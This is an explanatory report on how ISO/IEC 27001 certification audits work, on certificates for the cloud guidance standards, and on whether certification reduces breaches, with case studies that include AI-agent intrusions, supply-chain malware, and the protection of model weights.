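Once a company has settled its scope, a certification body audits the ISMS in three-year cycles. The first audit has two stages. Surveillance audits follow at least once a calendar year, and a recertification audit in the third year starts the next cycle. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, sets this pattern, and ISO/IEC 27006-1 adds rules for information security. Both standards are meant for audits against requirements, but ISO/IEC 27017 and 27018 contain only guidance. Certification bodies still sell certificates for them, and accreditation bodies differ on how to handle these certificates.

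### From the first audit to recertification

In stage 1, the auditors mostly read documents. At Larkfield, they would go through the scope, the risk assessment and the Statement of Applicability (SoA), and check that the firm is carrying out internal audits and management reviews. They would also point out anything likely to cause problems in stage 2, such as the lack of a cap on outgoing data, which Larkfield doesn't expect to have until March. Larkfield can fix such problems before stage 2 begins.

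In stage 2, the auditors check whether the firm does what its documents describe. They might watch an engineer log in to the weights storage, compare the accounts on the system with the list of four authorised people, and look for failed requests older than seven days. Watkins explains that a table in ISO/IEC 27006-1 indicates which Annex A controls an auditor might test on a live system or inspect visually, and suggests possible evidence for each. Larkfield wrote its own control on training data, LK-1, so the table has no entry for it and the auditors would have to devise a test. They might pick a batch of letters and ask who approved it and how the resulting model performed.

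Somebody outside the audit team then decides whether to grant the certificate, which lasts up to three years. A surveillance audit is shorter than the first audit. The auditors review internal audits, management reviews, complaints, changes to the ISMS and progress on earlier problems, and check only a selection of the other topics. Larkfield moves to a newer base model every few months, so the auditors may find a model at each visit that no auditor has seen before. The recertification audit covers the whole system again, including how it performed over the cycle.

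### Samples and nonconformities

Auditors work from samples. Suppose three of the 25 employees who can search Larkfield's logs should have lost their access. An auditor who checks five accounts at random has a 50 per cent chance of missing all three (20/25 × 19/24 × 18/23). Checking ten accounts lowers the chance to 20 per cent. A good auditor would improve the odds of finding one by starting with people who recently changed jobs. If a company runs many similar sites under one ISMS, the certification body can also sample the sites, so a certificate that lists a data centre doesn't prove that an auditor went there.

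When the auditors find that the company has not met a requirement, they record a nonconformity. It is major if it affects the ability of the ISMS to achieve its intended results, and otherwise minor. If they found the servers that kept failed requests for 90 days, they would probably record a minor nonconformity, because one outdated file caused the problem. If Larkfield had never run an internal audit, they would record a major one. Auditors can also treat several minor nonconformities against the same requirement as a major one.

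Before granting a certificate, the certification body must verify that the company has corrected any major nonconformity. If it can't verify this within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2. For a minor nonconformity, it only needs to accept the company's plan for correcting it, then check the result at a later visit. Larkfield could therefore receive its certificate while some servers still kept claim letters for too long. Certificates don't list nonconformities, so a customer would learn about this only by asking.

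### Does anyone on the team have to understand machine learning?

The final draft of ISO/IEC 27006-1 requires every auditor to know all the requirements of ISO/IEC 27001, as well as risk assessment and the documents an ISMS produces. Other knowledge can be shared across the audit team. This includes the Annex A controls and their implementation, "the current technology where information security can be relevant or an issue", and technical knowledge of the activity being audited. One auditor who understands model training could therefore be enough for a team of four.

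These competence clauses don't mention machine learning. The certification body divides its work into technical areas and sets the competence each one needs, and its accreditation body judges whether it has done so properly. A certification body that treated a model developer as an ordinary software company might send a team that knew web applications well but had never seen a training run. If the accreditation body noticed, it could object, since training is plainly part of the activity if it is in scope.

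ISO/IEC 27006-1 requires certification bodies to apply any extra competence criteria in a more specific standard, such as the part on privacy audits. No such part exists for auditing the security of AI systems. The closest standard is ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, which covers bodies that audit AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001. It doesn't apply to an ISO/IEC 27001 audit of the same company. A certification body may bring in an outside technical expert, and a buyer could reasonably ask an AI company whether its auditors did.

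ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024 dropped the numerical minimum for auditors' experience, which could help here. IAF's *Transition Requirements for ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024* (2024) gives four years of full-time practical work as an example of the old requirement. Under that rule, an engineer with three years' experience training models would have needed another year to qualify as an auditor.

Accreditation bodies did not have to check closely that a certification body had moved to the new edition. IAF required them to spend at least one day on the assessment, but not to watch the certification body carry out an audit. They do watch audits as part of their normal supervision, so they may find problems later.

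### Remote audits and audit time

Under the previous rules, a certification body needed its accreditation body's approval if remote work would replace more than 30 per cent of the planned on-site time. The 2024 edition has no such threshold. Instead, the auditors must state in their report how much of the audit they did remotely and how effective this was. If a client has few or no relevant physical sites, the report and the certificate must state that the client conducts its activities remotely.

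Remote auditing suits many AI companies, since an engineer can show access lists and logs over a shared screen as easily as in an office. But the engineer controls what the screen shows. An auditor in the building might notice a laptop left open or hear that everybody uses a shared account, which an auditor on a video call is unlikely to learn.

Certification bodies measure audit time in auditor-days, so two auditors working for three days use six. They start from the number of people working within the scope and adjust for factors such as the complexity of the technology. The 2024 edition lets them treat people differently if those people perform certain identical activities. Watkins expects this to allow a lower minimum audit time than before in some cases.

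The change makes sense for a call centre, where the five-hundredth operator adds little for an auditor to examine. It could work badly for an AI company with 400 people labelling training data. Because they do nearly identical work, a certification body might reduce the audit time, even though any one of them could plant poisoned examples. Headcount is also a poor guide to how much a model developer has to protect. A few dozen people can run a cluster that holds all of the company's unreleased models, so the certification body has to use the adjustment for complexity to add enough audit time.

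IAF also lists new requirements on audit time for extending a scope. According to Watkins, they are meant to give auditors enough time to make an informed recommendation. Without these requirements, a company could certify a small product properly and then add its main one after a brief visit. IAF warned that certification bodies might have to revise their contracts with existing clients because of the changes to audit time.

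### Certificates for guidance

An auditor can't apply this process directly to ISO/IEC 27017 or 27018, because a company can depart from their "should" statements without breaking a requirement. In 2019, SecAware blog's *The formalities of certification* described a dispute over this in SC 27, the ISO and IEC subcommittee that writes the standards. At least one accredited certification body was issuing certificates of compliance with the two documents. Its auditors must have decided for themselves how much of the guidance was enough, so the certificates depended partly on their competence and judgement. The post argued that certification is meant to be an objective test, and predicted either a crackdown or a change of wording.

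Two of EY CertifyPoint's certificates for AWS, one from 2017 and one reissued in February 2025, describe AWS's ISMS as "compliant with the requirements as stated in the standard" and then name an edition of ISO/IEC 27018, which states no requirements. AWS is more careful in places. Its *ISO/IEC 27017:2015 Compliance* page describes that standard as guidance and AWS's controls as "aligned" with it, but also uses the words "attestation" and "certification".

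Selling such certificates is defensible because a cloud company with a million customers cannot let each of them inspect its servers. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 27018 Accreditations* reproduces one of the standard's stated aims, which is to give customers a way to exercise their audit rights where individual audits would be impractical or would themselves weaken security. One outside audit against a shared list of controls can substitute for those audits, and it gives customers more information than an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate alone. However, two certification bodies can set different requirements for certificates that look the same.

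Clause 8.2.3 of ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024, which now applies to every accredited certification body, allows an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate to mention outside control sets but not to imply conformity to them. Larkfield's certificate could therefore mention that its SoA draws on ISO/IEC 27017, but the wording "Compliant with the requirements of ISO/IEC 27017" would be hard to defend.

It is less clear whether the clause prevents a separate certificate. A certification body could argue that the clause doesn't apply because a document about ISO/IEC 27018 alone isn't an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. But then it would be hard to justify citing ISO/IEC 27006-1 as the basis of the audit. EY CertifyPoint cited the 2015 edition on both of AWS's certificates.

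The blog's author also expected growing pressure for a cloud standard that auditors could certify against. ISO27001security reported in August 2026 that ISO does not intend to write one for cloud providers.

### What accreditation bodies do about it

Accreditation bodies have treated the same two documents differently. In Italy, Accredia's *Circular DC N° 13/2017* (2017) concerns accreditation for ISO/IEC 27001 "with integration of the guideline standard" ISO/IEC 27018. Under this approach, auditors still certify the ISMS, and the guidance expands what they examine.

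The American body, ANAB, has a web page for each standard. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 27017 Accreditations* describes the document as guidelines and adds that the choice of controls depends on a risk assessment. Both pages have a heading for the accreditations ANAB offers but list no programmes under it, which may only be a fault in the website. A buyer who needs to know whether ANAB's accreditation covers a particular ISO/IEC 27017 certificate should ask ANAB.

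AWS tells customers that EY CertifyPoint is accredited by the Dutch Accreditation Council, and that all countries with an IAF member recognise its certificates. That is a good reason to trust AWS's ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, but it doesn't show that the Council assessed how EY CertifyPoint audits against ISO/IEC 27017.

Japan's accreditation body, ISMS-AC, has gone furthest, deciding that a guideline couldn't serve as certification criteria and adopting a separate set of requirements.

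### Japan's cloud scheme

The requirements, JIP-ISMS517-1.0, extend ISO/IEC 27001, and an organisation has to meet both, according to ISMS-AC's *ISMS Cloud Security Certification*. Auditors check that it has appropriately implemented the cloud-specific controls of ISO/IEC 27017:2015 for the services it provides or uses, so a firm that ignored those controls would fail a requirement rather than just depart from advice. A guide from JIPDEC, which ran Japan's ISMS scheme until ISMS-AC separated from it in 2018, explains the additions clause by clause, including those on risk treatment and internal audit.

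An organisation can be certified as a provider, a customer or both. A firm such as Larkfield, which sells software running on another company's cloud, has to meet the requirements for both roles. Larkfield could pass even if the company it rents GPUs from had no certificate and had never been audited, but it would still have to meet every customer requirement.

ISMS-AC first set out the rules for auditors in an annex to its *Accreditation Criteria and Guidance for ISMS Certification Bodies* (2018), then moved them into a separate document in 2020 and later updated that document for ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024. The current version is *ＩＳＭＳクラウドセキュリティ認証機関認定基準及び指針* (2024). Auditors must know the relevant laws, cloud-specific risks and cloud technology such as virtualisation, and must keep this knowledge current through continuing training. An accreditation body could write a similar list for auditors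 of AI companies, with model training in place of virtualisation.

The cloud certificate must name the cloud service, so that readers do not assume it covers everything the company sells. It must also state the company's role and identify the ISO/IEC 27001 certificate it depends on. If it mentions ISO/IEC 27017, it must make clear that the standard is a guideline. The cloud certificate cannot outlast the base ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. If the certification body suspends, withdraws or narrows the base certificate, it must do the same to the cloud certificate.

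The Japanese telephony company CommSquare holds a base certificate that runs from 23 March 2026 to 22 March 2029 and describes its business only in general terms, such as "provision of telephony services", according to a company press release republished by Washinmura (2026). Its cloud certificate names seven products that CommSquare provides, including VoiceX AI, and two services that it uses as a customer, AWS and Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, which hosts OpenAI's models. CommSquare's customers can therefore see which AI supplier to ask about. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral give no comparable list of suppliers on the compliance pages described earlier.

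The scheme also sets out how much longer the audit should take. In 2018 ISMS-AC based the increase on the 114 controls then in Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001. It counted 40 for a provider, 40 for a customer and 80 for a firm with both roles.

| Role | Calculation | Increase used | Extra time on a ten-day audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud service provider | 40/114 = 35.1% | 40% | 4 days |
| Cloud service customer | 40/114 = 35.1% | 40% | 4 days |
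| Both | 80/114 = 70.2% | 70% | 7 days |

If Larkfield were in Japan and the services concerned needed ten auditor-days for an initial ISO/IEC 27001 audit, the cloud extension would add seven. The certification body would then add a further amount, which ISMS-AC calls α, based on the type of service, the system's configuration and the number of users. ISMS-AC doesn't give a size for α, so two certification bodies could quote Larkfield quite different totals. If Larkfield added the extension during a surveillance or recertification visit, it would not have to repeat stages 1 and 2. If it had the extension audited separately, it could expect about one more day. Its later audits would also take longer.

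The 2024 version keeps the 40 and 70 per cent but omits the fractions. ISO/IEC 27001:2022 has 93 controls, so the same calculation would now give 43 and 86 per cent. ISMS-AC presents the percentages as guidance, but calculating some extra time is a requirement. Four to seven extra days is still a substantial amount of checking, and a buyer cannot tell from an ordinary ISO/IEC 27017 certificate whether its auditors spent anything close to that.

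JIPDEC warns that the phrase "ISO/IEC 27017 certification" also covers certificates issued outside the official scheme. A buyer who wants the stricter version can look for the code JIP-ISMS517 on the certificate.

### How AWS adds services between recertifications

Cloud companies launch services too often to wait three years for the next recertification. ISO/IEC 17021-1 lets a certification body extend a certificate's scope through a special audit or during a surveillance visit, and AWS has used both. EY CertifyPoint issued AWS's ISO/IEC 27018:2019 certificate in November 2022, with an expiry date of 30 November 2025. During the last year of that cycle, EY CertifyPoint reissued AWS's certificates four times in under nine months.

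AWS's *2024 ISO and CSA STAR certificates now available with two additional services* (2024) reports that the first of these reissues followed a surveillance audit, which added two services. EY CertifyPoint reissued the certificates on 29 November 2024. The other three reissues followed what AWS calls onboarding audits. Ravasa and Parulekar's *2025 ISO and CSA STAR certificates now available with four additional services* (2025) dates the next reissue, which covered four more services, to 19 February 2025. AWS reported that the audit behind the 26 May reissue added three regions, and the audit behind the 13 August reissue added AWS Resource Explorer and AWS Incident Response.

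The recertification dates are harder to follow. Parulekar and Patil, in *2025 ISO and CSA STAR certificates are now available with one additional service*, describe an "annual recertification audit" that added the Taipei region and the AWS Deadline Cloud service. Recertification normally happens every three years, so "annual" is probably a slip. They also write that AWS added both since the last certification on 25 November 2025. That is five days before the old certificate was due to expire, so it may be the recertification date. Another onboarding audit added two services, and EY CertifyPoint reissued the certificates on 31 May 2026, according to thenote.app's *2026 ISO and CSA STAR certificates are now available with two additional services* (2026).

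AWS reports no findings from any of the audits whose results it describes in these announcements. A clean onboarding audit is not very surprising, since AWS chooses which services to submit and can wait until they are ready. The new services also run on systems for access, logging and staff training that the auditors have checked many times. This makes short extension audits reasonable, but if the auditors misunderstood those shared systems at first, the mistake could carry over to every service added later.

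A customer who needs a newly launched service in scope may have to wait a few months for the next audit. A new feature of a certified service seems to be in scope immediately, because AWS's list of certified services covers every feature of a listed service unless AWS specifically excludes it. If AWS gives Amazon Bedrock a new way to fine-tune models, for example, auditors may not examine that feature for months. AWS's own rules for changing software, which the auditors do examine, are supposed to cover that period. A customer who plans to upload sensitive training data to a feature that is a few weeks old might still want to ask how it has been tested.

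### Moving to the 2026 edition of ISO/IEC 27017

IAF's *Transition Requirements for ISO/IEC 27001:2022* (2023) was mandatory for certification bodies, and certified companies had a common deadline for moving to the new edition. Nobody appears to have set a similar deadline for ISO/IEC 27017:2026, which Estonia's standards body lists as valid from 27 July 2026, probably because it is guidance. Without a common basis for the certificates, no single organisation is clearly responsible for withdrawing the old ones, so each certification body or national scheme can choose its own date.

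Providers are moving slowly to the new editions. Salesforce updated the entry for its *ISO/IEC 27017:2015 Certificate* (2026) on 30 October 2026, three months after the new edition came out, but the entry still refers to the 2015 edition and gives a period that runs to 27 January 2027. AWS's ISO/IEC 27018 certificates of May 2026 still named the 2019 edition, nine months after the third edition came out.

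In Japan, the requirements would have to change first. In June 2026, ISMS-AC (2026) still listed JIP-ISMS517-1.0, based on the 2015 edition, as the criteria for cloud certification. CommSquare's base certificate refers to the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27001, while its cloud certificate uses requirements written for the 2013 edition.

The change should be manageable for a provider. An annex in the new edition maps the 2015 controls to the 2026 ones, so Larkfield could renumber most of its SoA entries in an afternoon. It would then have to consider the two new controls, on cloud service partners (5.39) and unauthorised use of cloud services (8.36), and reread the advice for both of its roles. Its auditors could check the result at the next surveillance visit. Adding the two controls would probably change the coverage of the SoA, in which case Larkfield would also need an updated certificate.

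Until providers move to the new edition, a certificate for the 2015 edition isn't a sign of neglect. But it doesn't show whether anybody has checked the provider's agreements with partners, or whether its engineers can copy model weights to a cloud account the company doesn't know about. A provider can adopt 5.39 and 8.36 before its certificate names the new edition, so a buyer can ask for those two entries in the SoA now.

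## Do certified organisations suffer fewer breaches?

No published study appears to have compared breach rates at firms certified to ISO/IEC 27001 with those at similar uncertified firms over the same period, which would be a good test. Researchers have instead looked at technical security in one industry, the effect of particular precautions, and share prices. Their results suggest that certification probably helps small or poorly organised firms more than large and capable ones, but the evidence is thin.

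### Careful firms may be the ones that certify

Comparing the breach rates of certified and uncertified firms could mislead. Suppose that 4 per cent of careful firms and 12 per cent of careless firms suffer a breach each year, with or without a certificate. If 80 per cent of certified firms are careful but only 30 per cent of uncertified firms are, the breach rates will be 5.6 per cent for certified firms and 9.6 per cent for uncertified ones. Certification would seem to prevent about 40 per cent of breaches, although in this example it has no effect.

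The bias can also make certification look worse than it is. Some firms improve their security only after a breach. Large firms with valuable data may be more likely to seek certification and also more likely to attract attackers. A firm with good logs will also notice intrusions that another firm would miss.

Some published claims don't compare breach rates. One is PECB's *No ISO 27001 certified companies among largest data breaches 2014 2015*. PECB is in the certification business, and by its figures only about 24,000 companies worldwide held a certificate at the end of 2014. If one in ten large companies were certified and certification had no effect on breaches, there would still be a 35 per cent chance that none of ten breached companies was certified.

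Pandey's student thesis compared certified and uncertified organisations across 40 major breaches, and identified access control, operations security and supplier relations as the most relevant areas for prevention. These findings may help an organisation decide where to spend money, but they can't show whether certified organisations have fewer breaches, because every organisation in the sample had been breached.

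### Studies of security

The most relevant study is Øyvind Toftegaard's 2023 analysis of Norwegian electricity grid operators, though it examines their technical security rather than how often attackers got in. According to the summary on his NTNU profile page, the analysis predicts that ISO/IEC 27001 certification has a significant positive effect for small operators, is inconclusive for medium-sized ones and indicates a negative effect for large ones. Perhaps large operators already had good technical security and certification diverted their staff into paperwork. But Norway is a small country, so a few unusual companies could also have produced the result.

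An older study of American hospitals found a similar pattern. *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013) used data from 243 hospitals to estimate how compliance and breaches affect each other. Compliance significantly improved actual security in hospitals with immature security operations, but had no effect in those with mature operations. The hospitals were complying with regulations rather than ISO/IEC 27001, and Kwon and Johnson measured perceived compliance. Still, it is plausible that a checklist helps most in organisations that have not yet done the basics.

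The best evidence on breaches concerns security precautions rather than certification. In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues used a compulsory Israeli government survey that asked firms which of 20 precautions they took and whether they had handled a cyber attack in the past 12 months. In the raw data, firms with more precautions had more incidents. The researchers attributed this to firms adding precautions after an attack, and to attackers preferring the kind of firm that buys a lot of security.

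To deal with the timing, the study used a government security directive from June 2017, at least a year and a half before the period the survey asked about. The sample was the 993 firms that knew of the directive. The 384 that said they had fully implemented it took 15.8 precautions on average, and 42 per cent of them had handled an incident. The rest took 14.7 precautions on average, and 49 per cent had handled an incident. Dividing the difference in incident rates by the difference in precautions gives a crude estimate that the share of firms handling an incident falls by six percentage points for each extra precaution.

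The full analysis also accounts for size, industry and use of cloud services. Among the riskiest firms, which were large, had high revenues and used e-commerce and the cloud, adopting all six basic precautions lowered the probability of an incident from 80 to 42 per cent. The six precautions are strong passwords, prompt updates, two-factor authentication, malware detection, software the manufacturer still supports, and encryption.

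That effect is large but probably somewhat overestimated, because the method assumes that firms which implemented the directive had fewer incidents only because they took more of the measured precautions. A firm that works through more than 140 pages of government guidance may also train its staff better or respond faster to warnings. This is a milder form of the selection problem. The survey also counted attempted attacks as incidents if a security team had to deal with them, and only about a tenth of the firms with an incident reported any harm.

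ISO/IEC 27001 could produce the same benefit if it led firms to adopt such precautions. But a certificate doesn't guarantee any particular set of controls, so the Israeli figures may not apply to certified firms.

### Share prices and sales

Several researchers have studied how investors react to a certificate. They estimate how a company's shares would normally have moved over a few days and subtract that from the actual movement. The difference is called the abnormal return.

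*The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* (Deane and colleagues, 2019) found a positive market reaction, whereas *The stock market impact of information security investments* (Malliouris and Simpson, 2019) found a negative one. In *ISO/IEC 27001*, Podrecca (2023) studied 143 firms listed in the United States. *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard* (Özmen, Heikkilä and Ojanen) reviews most of this work, including the two smaller studies at the top of the table, and calls the findings mixed.

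| Study | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tejay and Shoraka | 32 US companies | No significant effect on share price |
| Hsu and colleagues | 25 firms in Europe and the US, compared with uncertified firms in the same sectors | No evidence of a positive effect |
| Deane and colleagues | 111 US announcements, 2005 to 2015 | Abnormal return of +0.72% over two days |
| Malliouris and Simpson | 76 certificates in 24 countries and territories | Significant negative abnormal returns |
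| Podrecca | 143 US-listed firms | Higher profitability and labour productivity |

The two significant share price results may differ because of how the researchers found their events. Deane and colleagues used public announcements in outlets such as Bloomberg and Reuters, and a company is more likely to announce a certificate when it expects the certificate to win business. Malliouris and Simpson suggest that investors might dislike certification because it costs money to get and keep, and because they may suspect that the company is responding to a breach it never disclosed.

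None of this is much evidence about security. Malliouris and Simpson cite earlier work that found share prices rose after security investments a company could exploit commercially and fell after investments meant only to improve security. They also found a positive share-price reaction to 145 certificates under Cyber Essentials, a basic British scheme that many government departments require of their suppliers. Investors seem to be judging whether a certificate will help a company win contracts, and a company with weak security can win them too.

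Surveys of certified firms have a different weakness, which is that they rely on managers' judgement. Mirtsch et al. (2021) asked 125 German companies why they adopted ISO/IEC 27001 and what effects it had. Managers can describe what changed, but they don't know how many breaches they would have had without the certificate, and those who argued for the expense have a reason to remember its effects favourably.

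Because there are so few statistics, people on both sides argue from individual cases. A case can count against certification only if the company held a valid certificate at the time and the failure was within the certificate's scope. Both facts are hard to establish in the three cases below.

### SolarWinds

Attackers got into the process that builds Orion, SolarWinds' network management software, and in 2020 thousands of customers installed official updates that contained the attackers' code. Critics of certification sometimes say that SolarWinds held ISO 27001 and SOC 2 attestations at the time.

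It is unclear which certificate SolarWinds held in 2020, who issued it, or whether its scope included the servers that built Orion. The company sold many products, and a certificate or SOC 2 report for one of its cloud services may not have covered those servers. The case is therefore good evidence that a trusted supplier can pass an attack on to its customers, but poor evidence about ISO/IEC 27001.

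Even an audit that included the build servers might have missed the attack. The malware swapped one source file for an altered version while the software was compiling, then put the original back. An auditor who looked at the stored source code, or checked who could change it, would have found nothing wrong. The 2013 edition of ISO/IEC 27001 had a control on secure development environments, so an auditor could have asked how SolarWinds protected its build servers. But few certification audits would check that a finished program matches its source, because that is specialist work.

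### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup founded by former members of the US government's DOGE team, reported that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), which relays The Washington Post's reporting, attributes the access to flaws in other companies' administration and sales software. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages.

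Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but disputed its importance. The company said the researchers had reached a limited set of information from IT, sales and human resources systems, and that nobody had compromised its model weights, its source code or users' conversations with Claude. Its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and it blocked the access the same day. It had no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws, and said Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security.

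Abdullahi (2026) reports in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* that some customers' contact and account details were exposed. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of breaking the rules of its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

Anthropic's compliance page gives no scope statement, so an outsider can't tell whether the certificate covered the affected systems. A customer could request the certificate, which would show the scope and the certification body. A scope built around the API could plausibly leave out the system that stores job offers. Leaving out the sales system would be harder to justify if it holds API customers' details.

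Even if the systems were in scope, the intrusion wouldn't prove that Anthropic failed to meet the standard, because the standard lets a company accept some risk from its suppliers. The auditors would have a lot to ask about at their next visit, such as how Anthropic had assessed the software before connecting it and why its monitoring detected only part of the activity. Other companies face the same problem. Crónica Viva reports that Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI coding company Cognition, called connecting outside applications to corporate systems an enormous problem for everyone.

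Anthropic's statement about the weights is reassuring if true, because it suggests that the barrier between the office systems and the models held. Outsiders cannot verify it, because only Anthropic has the logs. Office systems also matter more than they seem to, because people often paste passwords and design details into chat messages.

### Delve and LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an AI gateway, software that lets developers send requests to many companies' models through a single interface. On 24 March 2026, two of its releases on PyPI, the main public library of Python software, contained malware that stole credentials. The software vendor TierZero says the infected releases were available for three hours and that LiteLLM gets 3.4 million downloads a day. That rate implies about 425,000 downloads in three hours, though not all of them would have been infected versions. Gateways are attractive targets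 because they often hold a customer's access keys for several model providers.

Apostol, in *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach*, reports a suspicion that the malware originated in an earlier attack on Trivy, a tool that scans software for known flaws. LiteLLM may therefore have been infected through the kind of tool that a firm would show an auditor as evidence of good practice.

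TechInformed reports that LiteLLM's enterprise page described the company as "SOC-2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certified", and that another page offered the reports to enterprise customers on request. According to *Delve did the security compliance on LiteLLM* (2026), a TechCrunch article, LiteLLM had obtained the certifications using Delve, a startup that sells AI-powered compliance software.

By then, an anonymous post had already accused Delve of inventing "evidence of board meetings, tests, and processes that never happened" and of deceiving hundreds of clients, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. The TechCrunch report adds the allegation that Delve used auditors who approved reports without real scrutiny. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* treats the accusations as established. It states that 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical, that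 the startup investor Y Combinator cut ties with Delve, and that a class action followed.

No court or regulator appears to have ruled on these allegations. Nearly identical reports are suspicious but not conclusive, because compliance software fills in templates, so much of the text would match anyway. The descriptions of what an auditor tested and found should differ between companies, so those pages would be the most useful to compare.

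Delve denies the accusations. On 20 March it said that it does not conduct audits or issue fake SOC 2 reports, that only independent licensed auditors issue the final reports, and that customers may use their own auditor. On 24 March, the day of the malware incident, it offered customers free re-audits and penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system with its owner's permission. According to WeMoral, Delve's chief executive called the anonymous source a hacker.

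If Delve's account of its role is right, another firm issued LiteLLM's ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. Press reports say Delve "provided" the certification, but they don't establish which firm issued it, whether that firm was accredited or what scope it certified. A scope limited to LiteLLM's hosted service might not have included the process for publishing packages on PyPI. A customer could have answered most of these questions in a few minutes by asking for the certificate before signing.

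The LiteLLM compromise and the allegation that its audit evidence was faked do not prove each other, though people have conflated them. A company with an honest audit can still install a compromised component, as TechCrunch points out. If LiteLLM's evidence was faked, a genuine audit might still have missed the weakness.

LiteLLM's chief executive, Dholakia, responded in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that the company would recertify for both SOC 2 and ISO 27001 with another compliance firm, Vanta, and was looking for independent auditors. LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* later announced the new SOC 2 report but no new ISO/IEC 27001 certificate.

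According to Inc., Delve promised to get customers through certification in days, a warning sign that didn't depend on leaked documents. Özmen and colleagues give 6 to 18 months as typical for ISO/IEC 27001. Software can draft policies in an afternoon, but an auditor also needs evidence that people have followed them for a while, and a firm a few days into its ISMS has almost none.

### The case for certification

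Certification bodies don't promise that a certified firm will avoid breaches. Amtivo, which sells ISO/IEC 27001 certification, acknowledges that the standard "cannot prevent cyber breaches" and claims only that it can improve prevention and make responses faster and more repeatable. A single breach at a certified firm therefore doesn't disprove that claim.

The stronger argument is that, to pass, a firm has to keep records and procedures that help it respond to an incident. Suppose Larkfield had used LiteLLM in March 2026. With an up-to-date software inventory, its engineers could have found out within an hour whether any server had installed the infected releases. The inventory would also list an owner for each server, who would know which keys to replace. The supplier register would list whom to contact, and the incident procedure would set out who tells the insurers and when. A firm without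 these records might spend two days working out whether it had a problem, and an attacker could use its keys in the meantime.

None of these records is technically difficult to keep, and a well-run firm would keep them anyway. Small firms often don't, because nobody has the job and customers' requests always seem more urgent. An annual audit gives somebody a deadline. This fits the Norwegian and hospital results, where the benefit appeared in small or immature organisations. But one estimate that Özmen and colleagues cite puts the cost of certification above €50,000, and at Larkfield the same money might pay for hardware keys and a good penetration test, with some left over.

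### Paper compliance

The usual complaint is that certified firms produce documents instead of security. South Korea's government has nearly accepted this criticism of its own scheme, ISMS-P, which is modelled on ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002. After a series of breaches at certified companies, it tightened the rules for revoking certificates in December 2025 (MLex, *South Korea sets tougher standards to revoke security, privacy certifications*, 2025). In April 2026 it announced a wider overhaul, aimed at what the law firm Shin & Kim calls "the gap between paper compliance and actual security". According to Yulchon's *ISMS/ISMS-P Reform in Korea* (2026), the main change is a move from one-off document inspections to continuous monitoring of how a company operates.

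Some of the numbers in the Korean debate are weak. Asia Business Daily's *ISMS Reduced to "Formal Certification"... Hacking Surges After Yoon Administration's Simplification Policy* reports a Democratic Party lawmaker's claim that damage at certified companies grew 16-fold between two administrations, while hacking incidents at private companies overall tripled. Without the number of certified companies in each period, readers can't tell whether the risk to each one rose. The lawmaker was also attacking the other party's decision to simplify certification and cut on-site inspections.

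The complaint is partly unfair to ISO/IEC 27001, because its auditors also look at live systems. IsecT's narrower criticism, that they mostly check whether the ISMS is running, is harder to rebut. At Larkfield, an auditor can confirm that only the four authorised engineers can open the weights storage, but finding out whether a skilled attacker could get past that restriction takes people who try to break in. ISO/IEC 27001 doesn't explicitly require a firm to hire such testers.

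Gandal and colleagues cite earlier research in which firms often adopted a security framework without evaluating whether its precautions made a breach less likely. A certified firm chooses its own measurements under clause 9 and can pick easy ones, such as the share of employees who completed a training course. Larkfield would learn more by asking a tester to steal a harmless file from the weights storage and recording how long it took anyone to notice. An insurer could reasonably ask for that result along with the certificate.

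## How far do the controls protect model weights from theft?

A company can use many ISO/IEC 27001 controls against weight theft, but it decides how strong to make them. Weights are information, so a company that includes them in its scope has to assess the risk of losing them, as it would for a customer database. They belong in the inventory of assets (5.9). Other Annex A controls cover access (8.3), authentication (8.5), encryption (8.24), data leakage (8.12), monitoring (8.16), staff screening (6.1) and suppliers (5.19 to 5.23).

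Agreements with outsiders can matter as much as passwords. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites two leaks of highly capable models, one from Meta in 2023 and one from Mistral in early 2024. Meta had been sharing its model with approved researchers, and Mistral blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Neither leak seems to have involved a break-in at the developer.

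### What the company decides for itself

Clause 6.1.2 doesn't require a company to say which attackers it is planning for. Larkfield's risk register describes "an intruder with an engineer's stolen password", which suggests an ordinary criminal. That seems reasonable for a 40-person firm that sells claims software. But a company training one of the world's most capable models could write the same line without ever considering a foreign intelligence service.

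The company also sets the strength of each control. For example, control 8.3 requires it to restrict access in line with its own access policy. If that policy lets 400 researchers download the weights, the company meets the control by blocking everyone else.

Finally, the company can leave harm to other people out of its scores, as Larkfield does. If a thief used a stolen model to break into hospitals' computers, the company could count its own lost sales and legal costs but not the cancelled operations. Its impact scale also has a top band, so a theft that ruined the company and one that endangered a whole country might both score 5.

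RAND describes a similar problem with general frameworks such as the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, which leave each organisation to define its own security requirements. Organisations can then end up with "wildly different conceptions" of what they need. RAND considers this reasonable when losses fall mainly on the company itself, but not when its security affects wider society.

### RAND's five levels

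RAND's alternative is a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, which has become the usual measure of how well weights are protected. RAND's researchers interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software and bribery to the military takeover of a data centre. They also defined five classes of attacker and worked with the experts to estimate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how feasible each attack was for each class.

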